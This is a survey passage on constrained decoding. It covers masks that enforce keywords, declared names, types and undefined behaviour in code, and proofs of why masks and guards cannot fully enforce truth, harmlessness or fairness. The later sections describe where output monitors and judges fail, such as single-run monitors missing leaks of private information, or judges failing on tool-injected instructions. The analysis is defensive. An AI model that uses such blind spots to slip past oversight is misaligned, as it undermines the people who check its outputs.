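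Sun and Meel's NFA-LM extends Ctrl-G's lookahead to nondeterministic automata. Such an automaton can accept the same text through several runs, so adding up the runs would count some texts more than once. NFA-LM puts the states in a fixed order and counts each text only under the first of its accepting runs. An exact count would still take too much computation, so NFA-LM estimates the total from random samples. Working backwards from the last position, it collects sample endings for each pair of automaton state and hidden state, and uses the number collected to estimate the pair's total probability. During generation, it pools the samples from all the states the automaton could be in.

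They tested the system on 500 requirements about keywords, such as "some keyword occurs exactly once", with texts of 1 to 64 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna graded the quality of the successful outputs from 1 to 4. (It was also one of the models in the test.)

| Method and model | Requirement met | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, GPT-5.6 Luna | 61% | 1.9 s | 2.93 |
| Prompt only, Gemma-4-E2B | 45% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
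| Mask only (XGrammar), Gemma-4-E2B | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G, Gemma-4-E2B | 43% | 156 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM, Gemma-4-E2B | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

Ctrl-G failed when a run exceeded 256 seconds or the available memory, mostly on the larger requirements. Its quality score therefore covers only the smaller requirements, the ones it finished. This is a more likely reason for its higher score than the one Sun and Meel give, which is that it calculates exactly. In the 232 tasks for which they could compute the exact values, NFA-LM's estimates were never off by more than about 0.3%.

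In the comparison with the plain mask, the prompts for the constrained methods named the concepts but not the rule, so the model could not plan for it. A developer would normally state the rule in the prompt too, which should make a plain mask intervene less often and may narrow the gap in quality.

NFA-LM's outputs satisfy the requirement however poor its estimates are, provided that some token keeps a positive weight at every step. This is because the weight at the last position is exactly 1 or 0, with nothing left to estimate. The guarantee about probabilities is much weaker. Sun and Meel bound the total variation distance between NFA-LM's distribution and the one with exact lookahead by $n\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted relative error of an estimate. With the test's settings of $n = 64$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 6.4, which is uninformative because the distance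 can never exceed 1. No bound covers the gap between the hidden Markov model and the language model it approximates.

### Items that appear without doing their job

All these methods check whether a sequence of tokens occurs. The sentence "I was unable to find a price" contains the word "price" but doesn't give a price, and a text can mention a required concept and then drop it.

Zhang and colleagues had people rate short passages that TULU2-7B wrote with Ctrl-G to continue a story or fill a gap in one. The passages had to contain given phrases, keep to a given length, or both. All of them did, but only 92% of the continuations and 79% of the insertions also got a quality rating above 3 out of 5. GPT-4, working from a prompt, did much worse, meeting both standards in 56% of continuations and 24% of insertions. The raters did not know which phrases were required, and their scores measure whether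 the text was fluent and made sense. A passage could therefore score well while using a phrase in a way its author never meant.

Arithmetic gives a stricter test, because the answer is either right or wrong. On 293 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, TULU2-7B's working left out at least one number from the question. Zhang and colleagues used Ctrl-G to make the missing numbers more likely to appear and took a majority vote over 16 attempts. Accuracy on these problems rose from 24.9% to 28.3%. The omissions were a sign of faulty reasoning, which was seldom corrected by including the missing numbers.

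A forced item can even contradict the request. *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Previti, Vandikas and colleagues, 2026) describes a laptop configuration in which a fast processor requires at least 16 gigabytes of memory, and that much memory requires an extended battery. A user asks only for a standard battery. If the model first picks the fast processor, which the user didn't ask for, the rules later leave "extended" as the only possible battery, so the result satisfies every rule but not the user's request.

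Their remedy is to ask the model, before each choice, whether any of the remaining values suits the prompt. If not, the decoder goes back and revises an earlier choice, in this case the processor. Previti and colleagues point out that the answer reflects the model's interpretation of the prompt and is not an objective measure of what the user wants.

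## Program properties a mask can check as code is written

A mask can force the word "price" into an answer, but no formal rule determines whether the sentence around it states a price. Program code is easier to check because the programming language's rules settle many questions of meaning. A compiler can determine whether a name refers to anything, whether a function receives the right kind of argument, and sometimes whether a division might fail. A decoder needs versions of these checks that work on unfinished code.

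### Names that must exist

A mask can enforce the rule that a program may use only names it has already declared, because nothing written later can correct the use of an undeclared name. But no context-free grammar can describe this rule. An ordinary grammar defines a variable as any identifier, meaning any suitable string of letters and digits, so it accepts both declared and undeclared names.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, the work that introduced free bits, prove this by reduction to a textbook example. Suppose a context-free grammar did describe all programs that obey the rule. Keep only the programs of the form "declare $w$; use $w'$", where both names consist of the letters a and b. Restricting a context-free language to a regular pattern leaves it context-free. The rule forces $w'$ to equal $w$, so removing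 the keywords leaves the language

$$\{w\,\#\,w : w \in \{a,b\}^+\},$$

which is known not to be context-free. A parser's stack returns symbols in reverse order, so it can match a name with its mirror image but not with a second copy. Robert Floyd, whose later work on partial correctness was Lamport's starting point, showed in 1962 that ALGOL 60 has no context-free grammar.

The mask therefore has to use the names in the text so far. Zhang and colleagues call their solution a decode-time grammar. Their system keeps an *environment*, written $\Gamma$, which lists each available name with its kind and other attributes. One of their test languages is TileLang, used for writing programs that run on graphics processors. A TileLang program declares buffers (areas of memory) and then passes them to operations such as `T.gemm`, which multiplies matrices. The system writes such a program in pieces:

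1. It reaches a gap where the program needs, say, a buffer.
2. It looks up the buffers in $\Gamma$ and inserts their names into a small grammar for that gap, for example `"A_shared" | "B_shared"`.
3. XGrammar turns this grammar into masks, and the model fills the gap.
4. If the new text declares a name, the system adds the name to $\Gamma$ before moving on.

In one run, a mask that accepted any identifier permitted 32,451 tokens at the first step of such a gap, and the model generated the name of an undeclared buffer, `ictensorA_dsp`. A mask that used the names from $\Gamma$ limited the model to declared buffers.

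The soundness theorem covers a grammar $G$ whose gaps the system has filled from $\Gamma$, written $G[\Gamma]$. Let $\mathrm{dom}(\Gamma)$ be the set of declared names and $\mathrm{refs}(w)$ the set of names that a text $w$ refers to. If every position for a reference is such a gap, and every gap offers at least one name and only declared ones, then

$$\mathrm{refs}(w) \subseteq \mathrm{dom}(\Gamma) \quad \text{for every } w \in L(G[\Gamma]).$$

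The proof is short because each reference comes from a gap and each gap produces only names on its list. The second step depends on inserting the list correctly. Without parentheses around the alternatives, "`T.gemm(`, then A or B, then `)`" would mean "either `T.gemm(A` or `B)`", and the grammar would accept unintended fragments. The theorem also assumes that the masking engine follows the grammar exactly. When Zhang and colleagues tested this, the engine accepted all 90 valid strings and rejected all 772 invalid ones. For whole programs, the system must also record every declaration correctly and drop local names when their block ends.

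A gap with no available names would be a dead end, so the system falls back there to a looser grammar that accepts any identifier. The guarantee does not hold at that gap, but it holds again at later gaps once the program has declared a name.

### Why a fixed set of grammars is not enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that an engine cannot avoid building grammars during generation by preparing a large library of them and choosing one at each step, even if it reads the whole prefix before choosing. They call a masking system *sound* if it never permits an undeclared name and *non-blocking* if it never blocks a continuation that uses only declared names.

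For each positive integer $n$, there is a program that declares only the variable $x_n$. When that program needs a variable, soundness excludes every name except $x_n$, and non-blocking requires $x_n$ to be available, so the set of permitted names must be exactly $\{x_n\}$. Each program therefore needs a different set. A finite library provides only finitely many sets, so two of these programs must share one, and it is wrong for at least one of them.

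If programs could use only $n$ different names, a library of $2^n$ grammars would cover every combination. For 20 names, that is more than a million grammars.

### Tests with database queries and kernels

SQL is a good test because a database's columns are known in advance. Zhang and colleagues used questions from Spider, a benchmark of databases with questions about them, and counted a query as correct if it returned the same rows as the reference query. On 30 harder questions with three runs each, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, got 76% right without a mask and 100% right with a mask that permitted only the columns of the relevant table.

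They also compared the mask with cheaper remedies on another 60 samples:

| Method | Correct | Nonexistent columns | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask that accepts any identifier as a column | 0% | 60 | 20.8 |
| No mask | 70% | 11 | 22.9 |
| No mask, valid columns listed in the prompt | 93% | 4 | 17.2 |
| No mask, up to four retries after errors | 90% | 5 | 40.0 |
| Mask with the table's columns | 100% | 0 | 6.6 |

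Listing the columns in the prompt achieves most of the improvement, though without a guarantee. The first row is a poor baseline because that mask did far worse than no mask. The rest of the grammar probably also contributed to the 100% in the last row. The SQL fragment that Zhang and colleagues print already fixes the table name, so the model has fewer ways to go wrong. On a set of simpler queries, 85% of answers were correct when the mask permitted any column in the database, and 100% were correct only when it permitted just the columns of the right table.

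Retrying also works only if the error is reported. Zhang and colleagues observed 11 kinds of error in CMake, a tool that configures software builds, and 8 of them produced no message. For example, CMake treats a misspelled variable as an empty string.

Larger models also invent names, often because they are better at a similar language. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 236 billion parameters, wrote `T.Buffer` where TileLang requires `T.Tensor`, following the conventions of a related language. All eight of its first unconstrained programs used such incompatible forms. With decode-time grammars, it wrote 20 programs with no invented names, and 19 of them computed correct results. The other compiled but needed more shared memory than the processor had.

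Building grammars during generation made the system 10.6 to 17.8% slower, in tokens per second, than XGrammar with a fixed grammar. It was 17.3% slower on average than unconstrained generation.

### Types

A list is enough to check whether a name exists, but the type of an expression can depend on what comes next. Suppose a TypeScript program has stored a number in `num` and continues with `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` expects a string, so a normal type checker would report an error. The model can still repair the expression by converting the number to a string. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, compare five ways to continue:

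| Next characters | Syntax mask | Type mask | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | blocks | blocks | the bracket is still open |
| `ber` | permits | blocks | nothing called `number` exists |
| `()` | permits | blocks | a number is not a function |
| `, 10)` | permits | blocks | the first argument must be a string |
| `.toString()` | permits | permits | the result is a string |

CodeLlama 34B chose the fourth continuation without a type mask, and the program did not compile.

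Their decoder reads the code with an automaton whose states record the position in the syntax, the declared variables and the types that the context requires. As in an automaton without dead states, every reachable state can still lead to a complete, well-typed program. To maintain this property, the decoder must determine whether an expression of one type can become an expression of another.

It does so by searching a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. The search starts at the current type and follows edges until it reaches the required type. For example, `.toString` leads from "number" to "function that returns a string", and calling that function leads to "string".

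The graph can be infinite because every function `f` in TypeScript has a member `valueOf`, which is a function that returns `f`, so `f.valueOf` has a more complicated type than `f`, and `f.valueOf.valueOf` has a more complicated one still. The search therefore skips types that look needlessly complex. It remains sound but is incomplete, because it blocks some valid programs, mostly ones that few people would write.

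A function must also return a value of its declared type on every path through it. Because this requires something to appear, the decoder enforces it by preventing the function from closing until every path returns. The model can always meet this requirement by writing a literal value such as `0` or `"a"`.

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of two standard collections of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. On average, 94% of the compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. When the models wrote programs from a description, the type mask reduced compilation errors by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP, whereas a perfect syntax mask would have reduced them by 9% and 5%.

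The tool supports only part of TypeScript, so the test kept every program generated without the mask that compiled, and used the mask only to regenerate the others. Some errors remained. One possible cause is the 300-second time limit, after which the test counted whatever the model had written, even if unfinished.

The gains in correct behaviour were much smaller. A program with consistent types can still use the wrong algorithm. When models wrote or translated programs, the share that passed their tests rose by 3.5 to 5.5% in relative terms. For Gemma 2 2B, for example, it rose from 29.1% to 30.2% on HumanEval. In repair tasks, where a model receives a program that doesn't compile and the compiler's error message, the number of working programs rose by 37%.

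### Asking whether any valid program remains

The type checker by Mündler and colleagues handles only one property and needed more than 11,000 lines of Python. *ChopChop* offers a general method that lets developers describe the property separately from the syntax. The decoder treats a prefix as the set of all programs that begin with it and checks whether any of them has the property. Program synthesis researchers call this question *realizability*.

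For example, suppose the output must be a sum of odd numbers whose total is even, and the model has written "1+2". The mask blocks another plus sign, because that would complete the even number 2. It permits another 2, because the number can still become odd, as in "1+221". The decoder reaches these verdicts in four steps:

1. It splits the prefix into symbols. The final "2" may be a complete number or the beginning of a longer one, so the decoder keeps both possibilities.
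2. It builds a description of every syntax tree that could result. The set is infinite, but the description is finite because it can refer back to itself. "A sum is a number, or a sum plus a number" covers sums of any length.
3. It applies functions called pruners, which the developer writes. One removes trees that contain even numbers. The other keeps sums with an even total, which are those whose two parts are both even or both odd.
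4. It checks whether any tree is left.

The last two steps can't always be exact, so a developer may have to write a pruner that keeps or removes too much. *ChopChop*'s pruner for TypeScript keeps too much, while Mündler and colleagues allow the opposite error.

A second property is equivalence to a given program. The pruner can check this exactly if the developer defines equivalence by a list of rewriting rules, such as replacing $x+y$ with $y+x$. A data structure called an e-graph compactly stores all the expressions these rules produce within a fixed budget, and the pruner keeps only programs in the e-graph. In the test, a model had to rewrite a formula in a small invented language, for example by naming repeated parts.

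The tests used three models with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters at five temperature settings. Adding up the published results gives these success rates:

| Method | Equivalent program (150 runs) | TypeScript that compiles (1,080 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 17% | 72% |
| Syntax only | 26% | 60% |
| *ChopChop* | 83% | 86% |
| Mündler and colleagues' type mask | not applicable | 96% |

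In the TypeScript test, the syntax mask did worse than no mask because *ChopChop*'s grammar covers only a small part of the language and blocks many programs that would compile. The type mask by Mündler and colleagues supports more of the language, which is why it did better.

A syntax mask can also accept English prose as code. Under the grammar of the invented language, CodeLlama-7B began its answer with an English sentence introducing a refactored version of the program. The grammar accepted the sentence because its words parsed as a series of function calls. The equivalence check rejects it because an expression with undefined names can't be equivalent to the original.

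*ChopChop*'s remaining failures resemble those seen in endless outputs. In one program written under the syntax mask, the model declared a constant and then tried to decrease it inside a loop. A type mask would allow the declaration, which is valid, but block the later assignment. A valid completion still exists at that point, but the model has already begun an algorithm that needs the assignment. It may then write spaces, comments, or expressions nested so deeply that the checker runs out of time. Each run was limited to 150 seconds.

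Checking usually added 50 to 230 milliseconds per token, while CodeLlama-13B takes 81 milliseconds to produce a token on the same hardware. In the TypeScript test, 96.4% of output tokens passed on the first attempt.

### Undefined behaviour in C

A variable's type determines what kind of value it holds, but some errors depend on the value itself. In C, dividing by zero is *undefined behaviour*, which means the language standard places no requirement on what happens next, so the program may crash or continue with meaningless results. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) extends constrained decoding to three such errors: dividing by zero, following a null pointer (an address that points to nothing), and using a variable before it has a value.

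Their first example is a function that receives a number `num` and contains `int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;`. `malloc` may fail and leave `x` null, and `num` may be zero. No later code can repair either error, so both violate a safety property. The second statement is harmless if the function first checks both values and returns when `x` is null or `num` is zero. The decoder therefore has to track what the preceding code guarantees about each value on every path.

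AGDecode describes these facts with an attribute grammar, a context-free grammar with rules that compute information for each node of the syntax tree from the nodes around it. The rule for division, for instance, adds the condition that the divisor is not zero. Where the model has not written anything yet, the tree has holes. The system translates the whole tree, including the holes, into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. For a prefix $u$, the solver has to decide whether

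$$\text{there is a continuation } w \text{ such that no run of } uw \text{ commits a forbidden error.}$$

A sound and complete solver would give an exact mask for the chosen grammar and rules, but real solvers sometimes time out without an answer. The decoder can then reject the token, which keeps the output safe but may block valid code, or accept it provisionally, since a later check may give an answer. Later checks cover the whole prefix, so a positive result also verifies the tokens that the decoder accepted without proof.

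Maghera and colleagues tested the second option with CodeLlama-13B on 77 programming tasks that involve pointers and memory, with a limit of five seconds per check. Of about 11,800 checks, 23% timed out. The solver usually took only one or two milliseconds to find that a token left no safe completion. Confirming that a safe completion existed took a median of 1.1 to 2 seconds, depending on the temperature, which is far too slow to do for every token.

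The slow checks mostly came in the middle of expressions. After `arr[i`, the index could be `i`, `i + 1`, a longer name that begins with i, or countless other expressions, and the solver has to account for them all. Once the statement is complete, only one expression is left and the check is simple. Maghera and colleagues therefore suggest checking at the end of each statement.

That would require backtracking, which their prototype lacks. If a check fails after several provisional tokens, any of them may be the cause. The order of symbols in C is also a problem. If the model tries to write `arr[` without having checked `arr`, the decoder can block the bracket, and the model can write the test `arr == NULL` instead. But a pointer access such as `*arr` begins with the asterisk. Once the decoder has accepted it, the model has to follow it with a pointer that is known to be safe, and in almost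 all such cases the output could not recover.

The published results include only solving times and individual examples, not how many programs were finished and free of the three errors. The rules also lack a full model of memory, so they can't guarantee memory safety in general. AGDecode shows that a mask can in principle depend on the values a program will compute, but its practical benefit is still unproven.

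### The limits of an environment of names

Zhang and colleagues list four classes of property that their environment can enforce and three that it can't enforce in general:

| Property | Enforced? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every reference names something that exists | yes | The mask offers only names in $\Gamma$ |
| Every reference is of the right kind | yes | The system filters the names by kind |
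| Declarations come before uses | yes, from one gap to the next | $\Gamma$ grows only after a gap is complete |
| Shapes agree, as in matrix multiplication | yes, if shapes never change | The system filters the names by shape |
| Values and numerical results are correct | no | They depend on what the program computes |
| The program terminates | no | No general test exists |
| Facts that can change remain true | no | $\Gamma$ records only lasting facts |

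In one test of the fourth class, Qwen3-0.6B selected a buffer with the wrong shape in 2.5% of cases when the mask allowed every buffer of the right kind. Filtering by shape as well reduced this to zero.

The last three rows describe cases that a list of names can't handle, but a mask that uses a stronger analysis can handle some of them. AGDecode can track whether a variable is zero, which may change from one line to the next. A mask can enforce termination if the language is restricted enough, as with the capped loops in the game scripts by Li, Rahili and Zhao.

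Correct results are harder to ensure, because the mask would need a precise statement of what the program should compute and a way to check it. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B write eight versions of a kernel for grouped-query attention, a calculation used inside language models. None compiled without a mask. When a mask enforced declared names, all eight compiled, but only five computed the right numbers.

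## Why masks cannot enforce truth, correct behaviour or harmlessness

The requirements people care about most are usually safety properties, even when masks fail to enforce them. "Never state a falsehood" forbids something rather than requiring that something eventually happen, and an empty output satisfies it. "Never give instructions for building a weapon" and "never write a program that deletes the user's files" have the same form. Failures such as the three kernels with wrong results therefore don't show that the violated requirement is a liveness property.

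A mask must also work out from the text so far whether a violation has become unavoidable. It may be unable to do so because the answer depends on facts outside the text or on other outputs, because no algorithm can compute it, or because later words can change it.

### Facts outside the text

Suppose a model writes "The museum opens at nine on Sundays". A mask computed only from the text permits the same tokens whether the museum opens at nine or at ten, so it must either permit "nine" when it is false or block it when it is true. More computation doesn't help, because the missing information isn't in the text. The true outputs form a different constraint language $L$ for each state of the world, and the decoder can't determine which one applies.

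An engine could look up the opening hours, but it would then enforce agreement with a source, which may be wrong or out of date. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, cites an ethnographic study which found that professional fact-checkers also reconcile claims with accepted sources instead of comparing them directly with the world.

Fact-checkers also have to settle what a claim means. "Unemployment is falling" is true or false only for a particular period and a particular release of the statistics, which agencies later revise. Kekatos and colleagues found that none of 121 works formally specifies how to turn a public claim into a checkable one.

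The property "the program does what the user wants" has the same difficulty. A program that sorts names by surname is correct for one user and wrong for another who wanted them sorted by first name.

### Programs whose behaviour no algorithm can predict

Other requirements depend only on the text, but masks still cannot enforce them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on the results a program gives and not on how its code looks, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result by showing that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for every program.

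*Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) gives a short proof. Applied to the property "sorts every list correctly", it runs as follows. Suppose a checker could decide this property. Take any program $P$ and build a new program $R$ that does two things:

1. It runs $P$ and ignores the result.
2. Once $P$ has stopped, it sorts the list it received, using a method known to be correct.

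If $P$ stops, $R$ sorts every list correctly. If $P$ runs forever, $R$ never returns a list. The checker's verdict on $R$ would therefore reveal whether $P$ stops, and since no algorithm can do that for every $P$, the checker can't exist. For another property, put a program that has it in place of the sorting step. (If a program that never returns anything already has the property, as with "never returns a wrong answer", apply the argument to the opposite property.)

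A similar construction rules out an exact mask. Suppose the model writes scripts in a language that executes statements in order, and the rule is that a script may not delete files. The script begins with a computation $P$ that touches no files, and the model is about to add the statement `delete("report.txt")`. If $P$ stops, the script will reach the deletion whatever the model writes afterwards, so the text including the deletion is a bad prefix. If $P$ runs forever, the deletion never happens. An exact mask would have to block the statement in the first case and permit it in the second, which would again solve the halting problem. The rule is a safety property, but no algorithm can determine for every text whether it is a bad prefix.

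*LLM Censorship* (2023) applied Rice's theorem to filters meant to stop language models from outputting malware. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider guards that examine the finished outputs of a model that can produce any finite string. They show that an error-free guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, every guard errs on infinitely many outputs, because a programmer could in principle fix finitely many errors by adding a list of exceptions. In that case, a guard that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many permitted outputs.

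Guards can still be useful. Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem sets no lower limit on the average error, because the outputs a guard gets wrong may be very rare. Most programs people want are easier to predict than one designed to defeat a checker. A developer can also restrict the language, as with the capped loops in the video game scripts, or enforce the rule while the program runs. For example, an operating system can refuse every request to delete a file without predicting what a program will do.

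A guard that checks finished outputs and retries can exactly enforce some requirements for which no exact mask exists. Suppose the output must consist of a program and a number $n$ such that the program stops within $n$ steps. The guard can check a finished output by running the program for $n$ steps. But when the model has written the program and not yet the number, a valid continuation exists only if the program eventually stops. $L$ is therefore decidable but $\mathrm{Pref}(L)$ is not.

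### Words that change what came before

"Bleach cures infections" is false, and dangerous as a complete answer, but the whole sentence may be true and useful if the model continues with ", according to a rumour that has put people in hospital". A mask that blocks the claim therefore also blocks this warning. If the mask allows the claim, it can require a correction before the output ends, but it can't remove the claim from the output.

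As with harm, whether truthfulness is a safety or a liveness property depends on how a judge treats unfinished text. If only the whole text counts, there may be no bad prefixes, because the model can always add "Everything above is false". Under that reading truthfulness is a liveness property, and its exact mask is nearly worthless because it would permit any falsehood and only stop the model from ending before it had written a retraction.

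Even a true sentence can mislead until a later one corrects it. Kekatos and colleagues discuss an observation by Chan and colleagues that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than it states. "Some of the passengers survived" suggests that others died. If everyone survived, the sentence is true, but it misleads readers until the next one adds, "In fact, all of them did."

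A developer can make violations final by requiring every sentence to be acceptable on its own. This creates the bad prefixes a mask needs, but it also rules out text that states a false claim in one sentence and refutes it in the next.

### Rules about many outputs

Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer loan applications and wants it to treat applicants equally. Two people with the same income and debts apply, and the model approves one and declines the other. Either letter could be proper on its own, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

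Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call such requirements *hyperproperties*. Whereas an ordinary property is a set of runs, a hyperproperty is a set of *sets* of runs, so it classifies everything a system does taken together. For equal treatment, let $x(t)$ be the facts that may influence the decision in run $t$, and $d(t)$ the decision. A set $S$ of runs is acceptable if

$$\text{for all } t, t' \in S: \quad x(t) = x(t') \ \text{ implies } \ d(t) = d(t').$$

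*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies a condition of the same form for agents that handle private information. In its example, an assistant that arranges meetings may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Two runs might have the same free slots and differ only in the reason for a busy one, say an ordinary meeting in one run and a confidential job interview in the other. If the assistant offers different slots in the two runs, its offer depends on the secret. Two finite runs are enough to establish a violation, so the condition is a *2-safety* hyperproperty.

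Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects none of these violations. The one-line proof sets $t' = t$ in the condition, which then holds because every run agrees with itself. Each run is therefore compliant when taken alone, so a monitor without false alarms can't flag any of them. Similarly, a mask for the loan letters that blocks no compliant output has to permit both "approved" and "declined" for every applicant, since a fair bank might have made either decision.

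A more capable judge doesn't solve this problem. Pandey and colleagues had nine language models screen the actions in a violating pair of runs one by one. The models approved almost all of the actions, but flagged the violation when they saw both runs together.

The bank could still use a mask if it adopted a stricter rule, such as "approve exactly when the debts are below a third of the income". This rule decides each case separately and gives applicants in the same position the same answer. But it excludes every other lending policy, including equally fair ones, much as a deadline excludes long arrays. The bank could also remove names and other irrelevant details before the model decides, which needs no mask. Comparing runs also helps, but a model that samples at random may give identical applicants different answers by chance. Pandey and colleagues show that comparisons then provide only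 statistical evidence of a violation.

### What a token limit changes

Real systems have token limits, which seem to solve several of these problems. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, there are only finitely many possible outputs. Any property of finitely many objects is decidable, because a program can store the right verdict for each one in a table. Amer and colleagues list bounded outputs among the cases where exact enforcement is possible. The limit also removes the open-ended part of liveness, since "eventually" becomes "before the limit".

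The table exists mathematically, but someone would have to fill it in, and the 128,256 tokens of the Llama 3 vocabulary give about $10^{511}$ sequences of 100 tokens. The bigger problem is that a length limit doesn't determine what any single entry should be. Even the short sentence about the museum has an entry that depends on the museum's opening hours. And no entry for a single loan letter can record that a *pair* of letters is unfair.

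Limiting the length of a program doesn't limit how long it runs, either. In well under 100 tokens, a program can search for positive whole numbers with $a^n + b^n = c^n$ and $n > 2$, and delete a file if it finds any. This program is harmless only because no such numbers exist. That is Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Checking whether a program breaks the rule becomes routine only if the rule also limits the running time, for example by forbidding deletions within the first million steps. A checker can then run the program in isolation for that many steps and see whether it deletes anything.

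Computing a mask may require an infeasible search over continuations, even if finished texts are quick to check. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows this with texts that consist of a logical problem, the sign "#" and a proposed solution. The problem is a formula such as "(a or not b or c) and (b or not c or d)", and the solution must assign true or false to each variable so that the whole formula is true. Checking a solution takes one pass through the formula, but computing the exact mask at the "#" requires determining whether *any* solution exists. This is the problem 3SAT, and 100 variables have about $10^{30}$ possible assignments. Good solvers can handle many large formulas, but unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method is fast on all of them.

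Correcting the way masking distorts probabilities is harder still, because it takes $F$, the probability that a prefix will end in a valid text. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that this kind of calculation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, even if the only requirement is a fixed length. Their proof uses a model that first writes $m$ random bits, which stand for the values of $m$ variables. If these values satisfy a given formula, the model ends at once. Otherwise it writes one more token first. The probability that it ends directly after the $m$ bits is therefore

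$$\frac{\text{number of solutions}}{2^m},$$

and anyone who computes this probability has counted the solutions. A mask can control the length of an output with a simple counter, but that counter doesn't supply these probabilities. Pachet and Roy designed their model for the proof, so the calculation may be easier for some real models. Their theorem does make an efficient method that works for every model very unlikely.

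### Enforcing a checker's verdict

In practice, developers replace the requirement with a program that accepts or rejects the output, such as a database lookup, a compiler or a classifier with a fixed threshold. If this checker always finishes and always gives the same result for the same text, the outputs it accepts form a constraint language. A system can then enforce that language exactly, but this guarantees only that the checker accepts the output.

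How much computation the mask needs depends on the wording of the rule. Suppose a classifier scores texts for toxicity from 0 to 1. The rule "No prefix of the output scores 0.5 or more" is prefix-closed, so the mask doesn't need to search over continuations. It adds each candidate token to the text, scores the result and blocks the token if the score is too high. Every text the mask permits is already in $L$, so the end token is always available and the decoder can't reach a dead end. The output may, however, stop mid-sentence. The rule "The finished output scores below 0.5" does require a search, because later words may lower a high score.

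A fixed checker can be very reliable when it has good data and a narrow subject. Kekatos and colleagues describe VeriFin, which compares financial claims with filed data and uses an automatic solver to check the arithmetic. In a test, VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92. However, the solver checks a formula translated from the English sentence, so if the translation is wrong, the proof is valid but applies to a different claim. Kekatos and colleagues call the result "a confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than having none.

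#### Truth-aware decoding

Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Truth-Aware Decoding*, build a checker into the generation loop. At each step an oracle, their name for the checker, approves or rejects every possible next token, and the decoder takes the most probable approved one. They prove that the output is always consistent with a knowledge base $K$, which they model as a set of token sequences. The proof needs the empty text to be in $K$ and the oracle to be *sound*:

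$$\text{if } x \in K \text{ and the oracle approves } w \text{ after } x, \text{ then } xw \in K.$$

With this assumption, the theorem follows by induction over tokens. But the assumption already includes the hard part, a component that can identify acceptable continuations. The conclusion is also only about $K$, so if $K$ contains the wrong opening hours, the decoder can repeat them without violating the theorem.

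The fact-checking component can also miss false claims because of gaps in the knowledge base. It is specified to block claims that conflict with the stored facts and approve everything else, so it approves a false claim about a museum that the knowledge base doesn't cover. Blocking every claim the knowledge base doesn't cover would block true ones too. Alpay and Alakkad prove that the decoder can never produce a true continuation that the oracle rejects.

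The consistency theorem also has a version in Lean, a proof-checking language, with a small demonstration. The demonstration uses a vocabulary of three tokens, "fact", "support" and "filler", and an oracle that rejects only "filler". The decoder outputs "fact" three times, which is consistent with the knowledge base because the knowledge base contains every sequence without "filler". The example shows how little the theorem depends on what the tokens mean.

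Alpay and Alakkad use accuracies of 72% for ordinary decoding and 89% for their method as inputs to a worked example. These figures are not measurements, so the paper provides no evidence about how often the method would prevent false statements in practice. Alpay and Alakkad estimate that a straightforward implementation would take 256 seconds for 128 tokens because it checks 50,000 candidates at every step, and that skipping and batching checks could cut this to about 8 seconds.

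### Judges that make mistakes

For most questions about harm, the available checker is a judge, often another language model, that blocks some acceptable cases and misses some violations.

Ray's theorem about gates assumed a judge that makes no errors. For a judge that can err, Ray also shows the best possible trade-off in a single decision between missing violations and blocking acceptable cases. Let $I$ be the information the judge receives, and let $\beta$ be the share of violations that the developer is willing to miss. Define $\mathrm{roc}_I(\beta)$ as the smallest share of acceptable cases that a rule using only $I$ must block if it misses at most $\beta$ of the violations. Neyman and Pearson identified the rule that attains this minimum. The rule divides the probability of an observation given a violation by its probability given an acceptable case, and blocks when this ratio exceeds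 a threshold. When the ratio equals the threshold, the rule may have to decide at random.

Suppose a judge gives one of three scores, with these frequencies:

| Score | Acceptable cases | Violations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 70% | 5% | 0.07 |
| medium | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| high | 5% | 70% | 14 |

A gate that blocks only high scores wrongly blocks 5% of the acceptable cases and misses 30% of the violations. If it also blocks medium scores, it wrongly blocks 30% of the acceptable cases and misses 5% of the violations. A gate that uses only these three scores and misses exactly 10% of the violations must wrongly block at least 25% of the acceptable cases. It reaches that minimum by blocking all the high scores and a random 80% of the medium ones.

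More information can improve the compromise. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of agent actions that had identical wording but differed in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge that sees only the action can't do better than chance on these pairs. When judges also saw the instruction's source, a 3-billion-parameter judge scored the unauthorized action higher in 56% of the pairs, counting ties as half, and a 7-billion-parameter judge did so in 97%.

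Small error rates add up over many decisions. If each of an agent's 100 actions has a 10% chance of being a violation, and the judge independently misses 5% of violations, then at least one gets through with probability

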